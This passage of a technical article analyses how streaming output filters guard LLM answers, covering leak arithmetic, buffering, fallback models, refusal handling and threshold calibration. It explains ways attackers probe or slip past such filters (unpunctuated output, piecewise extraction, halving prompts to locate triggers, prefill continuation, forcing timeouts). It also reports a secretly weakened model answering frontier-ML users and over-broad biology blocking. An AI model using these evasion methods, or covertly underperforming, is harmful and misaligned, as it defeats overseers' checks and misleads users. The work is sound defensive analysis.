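or 0.3 seconds, and unbuffered streaming leaks up to $d + 2rt$, or 24 tokens beyond $d$. A faster classifier therefore pays off twice, once in the check itself and once by allowing smaller chunks. A classifier that stores its intermediate results, as Anthropic's does, can score every token.

Sentences make natural chunks because each one usually contains a complete thought. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that releases text one sentence at a time. The model writes into a hidden buffer. At each sentence boundary, a guard model with 4 billion parameters scores the prompt and everything written so far, and the user receives the new sentence only if it passes. The model writes the next sentence during this check.

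Checking each chunk of text while the model writes the next one avoids most of the delay. The average test answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks of about 10 tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Stopping for every check would delay the end of the answer by 576 milliseconds, but if the model keeps writing, only the last check adds a delay, of 36 milliseconds. This holds up to 160 tokens per second, where a chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write. At 320 tokens per second, a chunk takes only about 31 milliseconds, so the checks fall behind and the total delay grows to 102.5 milliseconds.

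The 36 milliseconds is how much later the answer ends. The user still has to wait for the first sentence, which by the formula takes about 0.16 seconds at 80 tokens per second and 0.54 at 20. Yu and colleagues estimated these times by replaying stored answers with an average check time. On a busy server, some checks would take much longer than average, and a single slow one can freeze the display.

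The user sees only the sentences before the one the guard flags, so an answer flagged at its second sentence leaks one sentence. Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flagged about 80% of unsafe answers at the first sentence and 90.5% by the second. On the researchers' own test set, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer, it flagged only 55% at the first sentence. On WildGuardTest, it still had not flagged 5.6% of unsafe answers after six sentences.

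These figures count sentences from the start of the answer rather than the start of the harmful content, so they don't measure $d$. An answer that describes the foreman for a page before turning to reagents would need to be tested separately.

Checking more often causes more false alarms. SentGuard flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point, with rates between 4.5% and 15.2% on the four public test sets. That is far too high for a general-use filter that cuts answers off, though such test sets contain many more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does.

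Stopping unsafe answers early saves computation. SentGuard stopped them after reading between 5% and 27% of the text, depending on the test set, which saved 64 to 451 tokens per answer on average. A provider that checks only complete answers has to generate those tokens, but the total saving from stopping early is small where harmful answers are rare.

An attacker could also try to exploit the reliance on punctuation by asking for an answer without full stops. This gains nothing against SentGuard's buffer, which hides the text until a boundary or the end of the answer. But a system that streams at once and checks only at sentence ends would show the entire answer before checking it. A maximum chunk length solves the problem in both cases.

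### Larger chunks and a checker with a short memory

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots, uses much larger chunks. By default it checks the whole answer. For streaming, NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* suggests chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting made-up facts, and 128 tokens where speed matters more. The table applies the formulas to these sizes, again with 80 tokens per second and a 0.15-second check. A longer chunk would probably take somewhat longer to check, so the bottom rows are optimistic.

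| Chunk size (tokens) | With a buffer, first text delayed by | Without a buffer, tokens leaked beyond $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30 s | up to 24 |
| 32 | 0.55 s | up to 44 |
| 128 | 1.75 s | up to 140 |
| 200 | 2.65 s | up to 212 |
| 256 | 3.35 s | up to 268 |

Developers choose between the two right-hand columns with the toolkit's `stream_first` setting. When it is on, users receive tokens immediately while the software collects a copy to check. NVIDIA warns that objectionable text may already have reached the user by the time a check fails, and it leaves the application to handle that. The sample configuration in the same article turns the setting on and uses a chunk size of 200. A developer who copies it gets the behavior in the rightmost column, where up to 212 tokens, or about 160 words, can reach the user beyond $d$.

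Larger chunks help accuracy in this design because the checker receives only the current chunk and a short window of earlier text, 50 tokens by default. If the novelist's answer names a compound in one paragraph and gives the temperature for "the mixture" 300 tokens later, no single check contains both. A system that passes the whole prefix to the checker, as SentGuard does, avoids this problem, so its chunks can be as small as the speed of the checks allows.

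Passing the classifier the whole prefix at each check adds computation. Checking a 600-token answer in chunks of 32 tokens takes 19 checks. If the classifier starts from the beginning each time, it reads 6,072 tokens in total, about ten times the length of the answer.

Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, measured the same effect in a much simpler filter that looks for fixed text patterns. On 16,384 characters in 64-character chunks, rescanning from the start took 96.6 milliseconds, while a version that resumed where it left off took 30.2. With 512-character chunks, rescanning was faster, at 12.4 milliseconds against 29.4, because its simpler code does less work per character. Storing intermediate results saves time mainly when the chunks are small.

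### Streaming at once and checking behind

The large cloud platforms buffer by default and offer unbuffered streaming as an option. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running language models, defaults to a "synchronous" mode that scans each piece of the answer before sending it. In "asynchronous" mode, Bedrock sends each piece immediately, scans it in the background and blocks later pieces once a scan finds something inappropriate (AWS, *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*).

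AWS doesn't support masking sensitive information in asynchronous mode. Masking replaces a detail such as a phone number with a placeholder and lets the rest of the answer continue. It only works on text that is still on the server. Asynchronous mode is faster, but it is therefore of little use to a designer whose main worry is personal data.

Microsoft's Azure offers the same two modes for OpenAI's models. By default, it buffers text, runs its filters and releases the text in chunks. With the Asynchronous Filter, the user gets each token immediately, and Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text (*Content filtering*). At roughly four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, or about three seconds of output at 80 tokens per second, so an attacker could get a detailed paragraph from each attempt.

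In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the service flags characters 65 to 1,056 of the streamed response as matching protected text only after sending them all. This delay can also have legal consequences. Microsoft promises some customers protection against copyright claims, but warns that text flagged only after its release may not qualify.

In November 2023, Microsoft limited the Asynchronous Filter to approved customers with uses such as summarising and code generation, because it might display harmful text. Microsoft has since opened it to all customers. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the Asynchronous Filter for internal development tools and creative-writing assistants that can remove text from the screen afterwards.

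Those recommendations are sensible, but developers also switch with less thought, because buffered text arrives in bursts, which looks like a fault. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the popular programming toolkit AI SDK, addresses developers whose Azure output is slow and arrives "in big chunks". It passes on users' suggestion to select the Asynchronous Filter without mentioning how this affects safety.

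A server can smooth the display without giving up the checks. After a chunk passes, the server can release its tokens one by one instead of all at once, while the next chunk fills up.

A service can also skip the initial wait and send text more slowly than the model writes it. Most people read about four words per second, far more slowly than a model writes. Suppose the server starts sending immediately, but at 40 tokens per second while the model writes at 80. In the worked example, the checks run at most 44 tokens behind the model. The display falls that far behind after 1.1 seconds, so only the first 44 tokens go out unchecked, and every later token passes a check before the user gets it. The server has to do the pacing, since a technically skilled user can read anything that has reached their device. The slower display would annoy people who want to copy a long program, because a 600-token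 answer would take 15 seconds to arrive instead of 7.5.

### Pausing only on suspicion

A buffer delays the output for every user to guard against the few who might misuse it. OpenAI avoids most of that delay in GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra by pausing the stream only when classifiers on the model's internal activations suggest that it may be about to write something harmful. A separate check then examines the content, and OpenAI either blocks the answer or resumes the stream. The company uses this arrangement for higher-risk cases.

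In terms of the formulas, a probe that scores each token as the model produces it brings $c$ down to 1 and $t$ close to 0. The leak is then about as small as with a buffer, provided that the probe recognises harm as early as the slower classifier would. The slow check, which takes $t_2$ seconds, delays only the fraction $f$ of answers that the probe flags, so the average delay is

$$D_{\text{pause}} = f\,t_2.$$

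If a check takes two seconds and runs on 5.5% of traffic, the share that Anthropic's probe escalated in its own system, the average delay is 0.11 seconds. But about 94% of users wait no extra time, and the rest wait two seconds, possibly in the middle of a sentence.

The main benefit is that the provider can use a slow, careful judge. OpenAI sends concerning conversations to what it calls a safety reasoner, a model trained to identify which category of threat, if any, an answer falls under. If such a judge had to check every chunk of every answer and took two seconds per check, each chunk would have to be 160 tokens long for it to keep up, and every user would wait four seconds for the first text.

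As in any cascade, the first stage is the weak point. The system never pauses an answer that the probe misses, and a late alarm, like those the Iris probe raised in 28% of harmful conversations, comes after the user has been shown the text. OpenAI reduces this risk by also running an older kind of topic classifier and escalating whatever either one flags. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, the whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI doesn't report how much the pause contributes to these results.

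A visible pause may also help an attacker. When OpenAI had outside testers attack GPT-5.6, it gave them live feedback on the classifiers' decisions, which real attackers would not have. A stream that freezes at a particular word and then continues reveals a little of that information, and an attacker could rephrase the passage until the freeze disappears. A constant buffer hides this signal better because every answer has similar delays.

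### Taking text back

Retraction adds no delay, but it protects the least. The best-known example is from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. That month the Guardian reported, in *Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek censors itself in realtime, users report*, that the app began answering politically sensitive questions and then erased what it had written. One user asked about free speech in China and got a frank discussion, which the app then replaced with an apology and an offer to talk about maths, coding and logic.

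Retracting text after showing it is close to useless against someone who is trying to extract information. When DeepSeek retracted political speech, the user had already read the text and could have taken a screenshot. The deletion also revealed exactly which passage the company didn't want people to have, and it gave journalists a story. The mechanism would work the same way for weapons recipes.

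Retraction is useful when the user is not an adversary. A person in distress who has received a passage about methods of self-harm is better off if it disappears quickly, and a child may not have finished reading. This is why Microsoft tells customers of its Asynchronous Filter to redact flagged text in their own applications. There, retraction supplements checking behind the stream, which limits how much text must be removed. But retraction depends on controlling the screen. If the answer goes to another company's program, that program may have stored it or acted on it before the signal to retract it arrives.

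Voice assistants can't delete a sentence once the listener has heard it, so they have to rely on the other policies. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes voice models whose output the company checks during the conversation. The system can steer or interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message or end the call.

Voice checks need very small chunks because speech is slow. A person speaking at 150 words per minute says the equivalent of about 3.3 text tokens per second. If a model generates and speaks its words at that rate, a buffer of 32 tokens would mean almost ten seconds of silence. A slightly slower classifier matters little, since the model says only about half a token during a check of 0.15 seconds.

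### Testing the plumbing

All these formulas assume that the stream stops when the classifier flags it. But in Anthropic's 2025 red-teaming, the software fault mentioned earlier let up to 128 tokens through after a correct flag.

At 80 tokens per second, 128 tokens is another 1.6 seconds of text. Adding these tokens to the worked example raises the leak beyond $d$ from 44 tokens to 172. With $d = 20$, the attacker would then need four attempts instead of ten to collect a 600-token recipe.

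The classifier's own test results would not reveal such an error, because every flag was right. Anthropic's estimate of partial-output leaks would also miss it, because it assumes that the output stops exactly at the flag. Sharma and colleagues conclude that red-teaming has to cover the deployment infrastructure as well as the classifiers. Designers should therefore test for leaks at the client, recording every token that arrives and comparing its position with that of the flag. Text can still reach the user after a stop for ordinary reasons, such as a queue that sends its remaining contents when the stream closes, or a stop signal that has to travel between two machines.

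Frost, a system built at the Singapore company HEOSSI, shows how thorough such a test can be. It adds each new chunk to the prefix and checks the result before releasing or withholding the chunk. Each of its rules blocks an answer once two patterns both appear anywhere in it.

Even simple word matching is harder when text arrives in pieces. A harmless test rule, for example, might block any answer containing both the words "color" and "shape". If the first chunk ends in "color", the next may begin with an "s" and turn it into "colors", which doesn't count. The software therefore has to treat the match as provisional until the next character arrives. Once "color" has appeared as a complete word and a later chunk ends in "shape", the system withholds that chunk, even though the next character might have been an "s".

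Frost took 10,000 texts and split each one in ten random ways. For texts known to break a rule, Frost also tried every possible split into two parts. The test compared fast versions in Python and TypeScript with a slow reference version that rescans everything. All three withheld the same chunk in all 101,653 cases. This shows that the fast versions apply the rules correctly to split text, but not that the rules catch all harmful text, since they can't recognise a paraphrase. A language-model classifier couldn't pass quite the same test, because its scores may legitimately change as it reads more text. But it should still meet the most important requirement, that nothing reaches the user after a flag, however the text is split. A developer can check this with a harmless marker phrase that the filter treats as forbidden.

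Unfiltered text can also reach the user without any flag. If Azure's content filter is down or takes too long, Microsoft completes the request without filtering and records an error in the response. An application that doesn't check for that error will show the text as if it had passed. Microsoft also warns that when the filter blocks a long answer to a non-streaming request, the response can in rare cases include part of the answer, though it normally includes none.

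Letting text through when the filter fails keeps a general chatbot running during an outage, and for mild harms that may be the right choice. But if the filter is there to block help with weapons, letting text through gives attackers a reason to look for inputs that make the filter time out. Frost's system can run its fast and slow versions side by side and block the answer whenever they disagree. A provider that wants the same caution should switch the classifier off in a test and confirm that the user receives nothing.

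## What happens after a filter stops an answer

A trained refusal is a complete answer, so the application displays it like any other and the conversation continues. If the novelist asks for the factory's production route, a well-trained model can explain why it won't give one and offer to describe the gauges and the foreman instead.

A filter can stop an answer mid-sentence, for example at "The process starts in a steel reactor on the ground floor, where the". The model can't add an explanation because the filter has ended its turn, so whatever the user reads next has to come from the application or another model.

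### Detecting the stop

When a filter stops an answer, Anthropic's API sets the `stop_reason` field to "refusal". Another field, `stop_details`, gives a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a short explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to display the explanation but not to write code that depends on its wording, which may change. The category and explanation can both be empty, so a program should check `stop_reason` instead.

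A developer can easily overlook these stops. The response has the HTTP status code 200, which means success, so a dashboard that counts errors won't include it. A batch job lists the refused request as "succeeded". In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", so the developer has to check `stop_details` as well.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists refusals that the model writes itself as standard text responses, so a count of "refusal" signals would leave them out. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a launch guide from June 2026 (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), instead describes both these refusals and filter stops as producing the "refusal" signal. A developer who needs to tell the two apart should test how the model in use reports them.

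### Clearing up the conversation

Anthropic currently says to "treat any partial output as incomplete and discard it". The application should delete the text from the saved conversation and, where it controls the display, from the screen. This matters even when the text itself is harmless, because an answer about a medicine may be worse than no answer if it breaks off before the warning.

The application then needs its own message. A useful one would tell the user that an automated check stopped the answer, name the broad subject and suggest what to try next. It shouldn't accuse the user of anything, because the classifiers make mistakes and also check material the user never typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a file, a stored memory or a web search result can trigger a block.

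Before continuing, the application has to remove or rephrase the refused turn, or clear the whole history. Otherwise the classifier receives the same material with the next request, and Anthropic warns that the refusals will continue. Anthropic's sample code clears the whole history, which is simple and reliable, but the novelist would lose an afternoon's discussion of the plot.

Removing only the latest turn preserves that discussion, but it works only if that turn caused the stop. If the cause was a file uploaded twenty turns earlier, the application has to edit the earlier turn, which creates another problem on newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the API for Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if an earlier message has changed and the request still includes the model's reasoning blocks from later turns, so the application has to remove those blocks too.

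### Passing the request to another model

An application can also send the blocked request to another, usually less capable, model, which is called fallback. Anthropic made fallback central to Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026. It argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that an answer from its next-best model was far better for the user than an outright refusal.

Falling back to a less capable model makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's skill. The weaker model can discuss the same biology question with less risk of helping someone do something new and dangerous, and it has its own safeguards. Fallback would not help against a slur or a leaked home address, because a weaker model can write those just as well.

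The table shows the arrangements for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as of November 2026.

| Subject of the blocked request | Model that answers instead | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as exploits and malware | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Much dual-use biology and chemistry, such as virology and drug design | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Some frontier-model development, such as large-scale training infrastructure | Opus 5 | Yes |
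| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | None | Yes |

At launch, Anthropic used Opus 4.8 for every fallback. It received most biology and chemistry questions, as well as suspected attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic now blocks those suspected attempts outright.

In Anthropic's apps, fallback is on by default. The app reruns the request on Opus, shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. If they do and the original request is still in the conversation, the same classifier may fire again. If the user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

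In the API, fallback is off by default, so a blocked request returns a refusal. To turn it on, a developer must include a `fallbacks` setting in each request, either "default", which lets Anthropic choose the model by category, or a list of up to three models. Developers can also run the retry in their own software. The API's built-in fallback switches models only after a classifier block. If Fable is overloaded, the application gets the ordinary error, and if the fallback model is overloaded, the application gets the refusal.

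If the filter stops Fable's answer before any output, Opus writes the whole answer, but the user has waited for both attempts. If the filter stops it midstream, Opus continues from Fable's unfinished text in the same stream, with a marker where Opus takes over. This is an exception to the rule about discarding partial output. When the application isn't streaming, the API discards the unfinished text and Opus starts over.

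Continuing another model's text is risky. Qi and colleagues' prefilling attack worked by supplying the opening of a harmful answer. Opus 4.8 normally rejects requests that supply part of its answer, but Anthropic makes an exception for some retries after a midstream block. In *Fallback credit*, Anthropic tells developers to resend the refused request unchanged and append the refused response. An attacker has less control over this opening than over an ordinary prefill, but Opus still continues text that a classifier has just stopped. For the most serious subjects, starting a new answer seems safer.

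For about an hour after a fallback, the API tries to send later turns of the conversation straight to the model that answered. This avoids repeated refusals, but one false alarm can keep a user on the weaker model after the subject has changed.

### What a blocked request costs

When a filter blocks an answer midstream, Anthropic charges for the input and for "the output already streamed at normal rates". When the block comes before any output, it charges only in the categories marked in the table. It charges separately for the fallback answer, but gives a credit to offset the cost of caching the conversation for a second model.

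Suppose a conversation of 10,000 tokens goes to Fable 5.2, which costs \$8 per million input tokens and \$40 per million output tokens. If a filter blocks the answer before any output, the charge is 8 cents for a biology block and nothing for a cybersecurity block. If it blocks the answer after 500 tokens of output, the charge is 10 cents for either. An 800-token answer from Opus would add 7 cents, before any discount for cached text.

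On 2 June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for refusals that arrived before any output. The June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* also exempted them from rate limits, the caps on how much a customer can send in a given time. On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for them in three categories, and refused requests now count against rate limits.

Anthropic said it aimed to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it chose categories in which it measures few false positives. The charge alone is a weak deterrent to someone testing short prompts, since a thousand blocked prompts of 500 tokens would cost \$4, compared with \$800 for a thousand of 100,000 tokens. Rate limits probably matter more against short prompts. Anthropic still does not charge for cybersecurity blocks that occur before any output, which is fair to customers because it tells them to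 expect frequent fallbacks even on routine security work.

### Fable 5's undisclosed restriction

At launch, Fable 5 had one safeguard that let the model answer instead of refusing or switching to another model. When a classifier detected work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them, Anthropic deliberately made Fable's answer less useful and didn't tell the user.

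Anthropic had disclosed the policy itself in the model's 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which lists three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, steering the model by altering its activations, and adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

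Anthropic was concerned that Fable might help other companies build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards, and its *System Card* (2026) still describes this concern. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

People who often disagree with one another quickly criticized the hidden limits, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, feared for people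 applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic had the right to impose restrictions that frustrate users, but called the hidden restriction "the damaging part of the safety story".

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. A spokesperson apologised, telling Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. The company amended the system card on 11 June. It kept the restriction on frontier-model work. Willison (2026) argued in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company should have dropped that restriction altogether.

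The critics were right about the secrecy. Someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for weeks, when an open refusal would have let them look for help elsewhere. Users also can't report false positives they don't know about, so Anthropic would have had trouble measuring its mistakes. Secrecy would have damaged trust well beyond 0.03% of traffic, because anyone doing machine-learning work would have had reason to wonder whether a poor answer had been deliberately weakened.

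### What a visible stop tells an attacker

In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it kept the safeguard secret because attackers can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard could be ready sooner and be narrower, with very few false positives. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that false positives might rise.

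A visible stop gives an attacker the same kind of feedback as a visible pause. If one phrase in a 1,000-word prompt triggers the filter, an attacker can find it in about ten attempts by submitting half of the prompt, seeing whether the filter stops the answer, and repeating with whichever half contains the phrase. A search this simple doesn't usually work on classifiers that weigh the whole exchange, so probing them takes more trial and error.

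An attacker can already tell that the stream has broken off, so a notice mainly adds the category of content that triggered the filter. To hide the stop, a provider would have to present a substitute answer as the real one. Even then, an attacker could test any code in it or compare it with another model's answer. These checks take longer and are less conclusive than seeing the stream break off, so secrecy has some defensive value, but its drawbacks fall mostly on honest users.

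Providers can make probing harder without deceiving anyone. They can use a release buffer, withhold the classifier's score and the passage that triggered the filter, and limit or ban accounts that keep triggering it. Anthropic also keeps Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

A reasonable rule is to disclose every intervention that changes the answer, but not monitoring that leaves it unchanged. Anthropic's apps now disclose fallbacks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the apps will show a notice each time, naming the model that answered.

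### When an agent has already acted

An agent acts by making tool calls. The model writes structured text that names a tool and its inputs, and the application runs the tool and returns the result to the model. A filter can stop the model's next message, but it can't undo what earlier tool calls did, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

If the filter stops the model while it is writing a tool call, the call will usually be incomplete. Bricken and colleagues warn that a program can't parse it, and Anthropic tells developers to drop any unfinished call to their own tools. Developers shouldn't repair it. Some software automatically closes missing quotation marks and brackets, which could turn a truncated command to delete `/novel/drafts/old` into one to delete `/novel`.

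The application should therefore wait for the whole response before it runs anything. It should confirm that the stop reason isn't "refusal", that the call is complete, and that its inputs fall within what the user authorised. If a separate classifier checks actions, the application should also wait for its result on the full call. For actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, the application can also ask a person to approve. Since September, Managed Agents has had a setting that lets Anthropic's server evaluate each call and then run it, deny it or pause for approval.

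A stop between two tool calls can leave a job half done. Suppose an agent has sent 40 of 100 invoices when a classifier blocks its next message. If the application restarts the task on a fallback model, the first 40 customers may get a second invoice. For tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, some retries can continue from the partial response without repeating completed calls. For other tools, the developer has to record what the agent has done and give that record to the fallback model. After a midstream fallback, that model receives only the text of the unfinished response, without its reasoning or tool calls.

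Refusals need more careful handling when an agent starts other agents. When Fable refuses one subagent's request, only that subagent moves to Opus. Model calls made inside a tool don't inherit the fallback setting. A coordinating program that treats every status of 200 as a finished job may accept an empty refusal as a valid result. Anthropic recommends logging each refusal and each answer from a fallback model, and raising an alert when the two counts diverge.

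OpenAI runs classifiers that check GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and automatically stop anything suspicious. When the classifiers pause a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action before the agent continues, but in the API the task stops. OpenAI warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

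Asking the user makes sense here because the monitor is meant to detect a model exceeding its instructions, and the user knows what those were. Asking would be a poor response to suspected misuse, since the user approving the action might be the attacker. An API task may have nobody watching it, so stopping is the cautious default. Developers who run long tasks on Astra through the API should save progress regularly and build their own way for someone to inspect and resume a stopped task.

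## Balancing missed harm against blocked harmless requests

The provider partly controls how often a filter interrupts legitimate work by setting the threshold for blocking an answer. Some harmless answers get higher harm scores than some harmful ones, so lowering the threshold to catch more attacks also blocks more harmless answers.

### Setting the threshold

In theory, the threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is harmful, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of showing a harmful answer and $C_{\text{block}}$ the cost of stopping a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ exceeds $(1-p)\,C_{\text{block}}$, which means when

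$$p > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If missing a harmful answer and blocking a harmless one are equally bad, the provider should block answers that score above 0.5. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the provider should block answers that score above 0.001, although nearly all the answers just above that score are harmless. A provider can therefore reasonably make its weapons filter far more sensitive than its rudeness filter.

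The formula is hard to use directly because nobody can credibly quantify the harm of a chemical attack, and a classifier's score is rarely a true probability. A provider can instead set a maximum false-positive rate and catch as many attacks as possible within that limit.

Anthropic did this for its 2025 classifiers. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

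- On conversations of several turns from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model's.
- On single questions from WildChat, the rate could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, it could rise by at most 5 points.

The two thresholds have to be set together because wrong blocks from both classifiers count toward the first limit. Suppose each classifier wrongly blocks 0.3% of conversations, with no overlap. The total of 0.6% exceeds that limit, so one threshold has to go up, and the search finds which one can be raised with the fewest extra attacks getting through.

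For the systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic tightened the target to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public dataset. Three systems calibrated to this target refused fewer requests on live traffic, between 0.036% and 0.073%. A provider can start with a public dataset but still has to measure the refusal rate on its own traffic.

### More checks, more false alarms

As noted earlier, each check by a streaming filter is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each check of a harmless answer wrongly fires once in 10,000 times, and the filter checks a 500-token answer at every token. If the checks were independent, the share of harmless answers that it stopped would be

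$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{500} \approx 4.9\%.$$

In practice, neighbouring scores come from almost the same text, so false alarms tend to cluster. Only the first alarm in a cluster can stop an answer, so the rate of wrongly stopped answers is lower than it would be if the scores were independent. If all 500 scores rose and fell together, the rate would be 0.01%, the same as for a single check. If they rose and fell together only within each of 25 independent 20-token passages, the rate would be about 0.25%. Averaging scores over neighbouring tokens, as Anthropic's probe does, also reduces false alarms by removing isolated spikes.

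Since the amount of correlation is hard to guess, a designer should calibrate on whole answers instead of single checks. One way is to run the filter over 10,000 harmless answers, record the highest score each one reaches, and set the threshold so that only ten exceed it. The filter then blocks 0.1% of these answers, a rate that already includes the effect of correlation. Because this estimate rests on only ten blocked answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

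The answers in this test need to be as long as those in real use. A threshold that works for 200-token chat replies will cause more false alarms when a coding agent writes 20,000 tokens. False alarms also accumulate over a session. If a filter wrongly stops 0.05% of requests, and the stops are independent, 4.9% of sessions with 100 requests will contain at least one wrongful stop.

### Why most flagged users can be innocent

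Suppose a service has 10 million users in a month and 1,000 of them want help with a weapon. Its filter flags 95% of these attackers at least once and 0.1% of everyone else. All these numbers are hypothetical. The filter flags 950 attackers and 9,999 innocent people, so the chance that a flagged user is an attacker is

$$\frac{950}{950 + 9{,}999} \approx 8.7\%.$$

Only 8.7% of flagged users are attackers, even though the filter correctly clears 99.9% of innocent users. Catching every attacker would raise that share to just 9.1%, while cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would raise it to about 49%.

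Acting only on users whom the filter flags in two different months could still affect many innocent people, because the same work can trigger it repeatedly. If false alarms were random, only about ten innocent people would be flagged twice, compared with roughly 900 attackers. But a toxicologist whose work sets off the filter in May will probably set it off again in June. If half of the 9,999 innocent users do work that the filter flags every month, about 5,000 of them would be flagged twice, outnumbering the attackers by more than five to one.

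Even repeated flags are therefore weak grounds for banning someone. They are much better grounds for running a second check or answering with a weaker model, because an innocent person loses little from either.

### Anthropic's record on live traffic

Anthropic has published several false-positive figures, which measure different things.

| System | Reported rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
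| 2025 prototype | about 44% | Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved version, same weapons | about 1.74% | False positives on Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | +0.38 points | Refusals added in 5,000 conversations |
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | Live requests refused, first week |
| Probe and text classifier | 0.05% | Live queries flagged in a month |

The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its designers put robustness first, and it refused 44% of its traffic, which would have made it unusable as a product. For the successor, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples in more ways.

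The successor's best-known figure, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, comes from a version that covered only chemical weapons. When the improved method covered the same wider scope as the prototype, its false-positive rate was about 1.74%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 44%. The 0.38-point increase is also based on only 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

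In the shadow deployment of December 2025, Anthropic's probe and text classifier flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's announcement calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure in the paper covers all queries. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, in which case the false-positive rate was lower than 0.05%.

The announcement also calls 0.05% an 87% drop from the original classifiers, using the 0.38 figure as the baseline. The paper's own table lists a rate of 0.073% for the "last generation", which would make the drop only about a third. The two baselines are different systems. For the later paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt the old two-classifier design, set it to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and measured it in its first week on live traffic. That refusal limit was stricter than the one behind the 0.38 figure. The paper cites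 both numbers without reconciling them.

The 0.073% is the better baseline because it comes from live traffic and from a system with a similar calibration. By that measure, most of the improvement since the 0.38 figure came before the probe was added, and much of it probably came from the stricter threshold. The two systems between the rebuilt design and the final one refused slightly less often than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The probe mainly reduced the compute the filter needs, and the final system also held up best under attack.

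### Fable 5 and its wide safety margin

When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable to the 0.05% figure, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers covered far more topics, including cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry. Being flagged also had milder consequences, since the user normally got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal.

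Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It did not want to delay the whole model for the extra weeks or months that a narrower classifier would have taken. Anthropic also judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, which in the cost formula means a very large $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a very low threshold.

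The classifier also blocked some requests that were very likely harmless because they were close to dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. It makes it harder for an attacker to get a dangerous request through by making it look slightly more innocent. At launch, the margin was so wide that it included ordinary medical questions.

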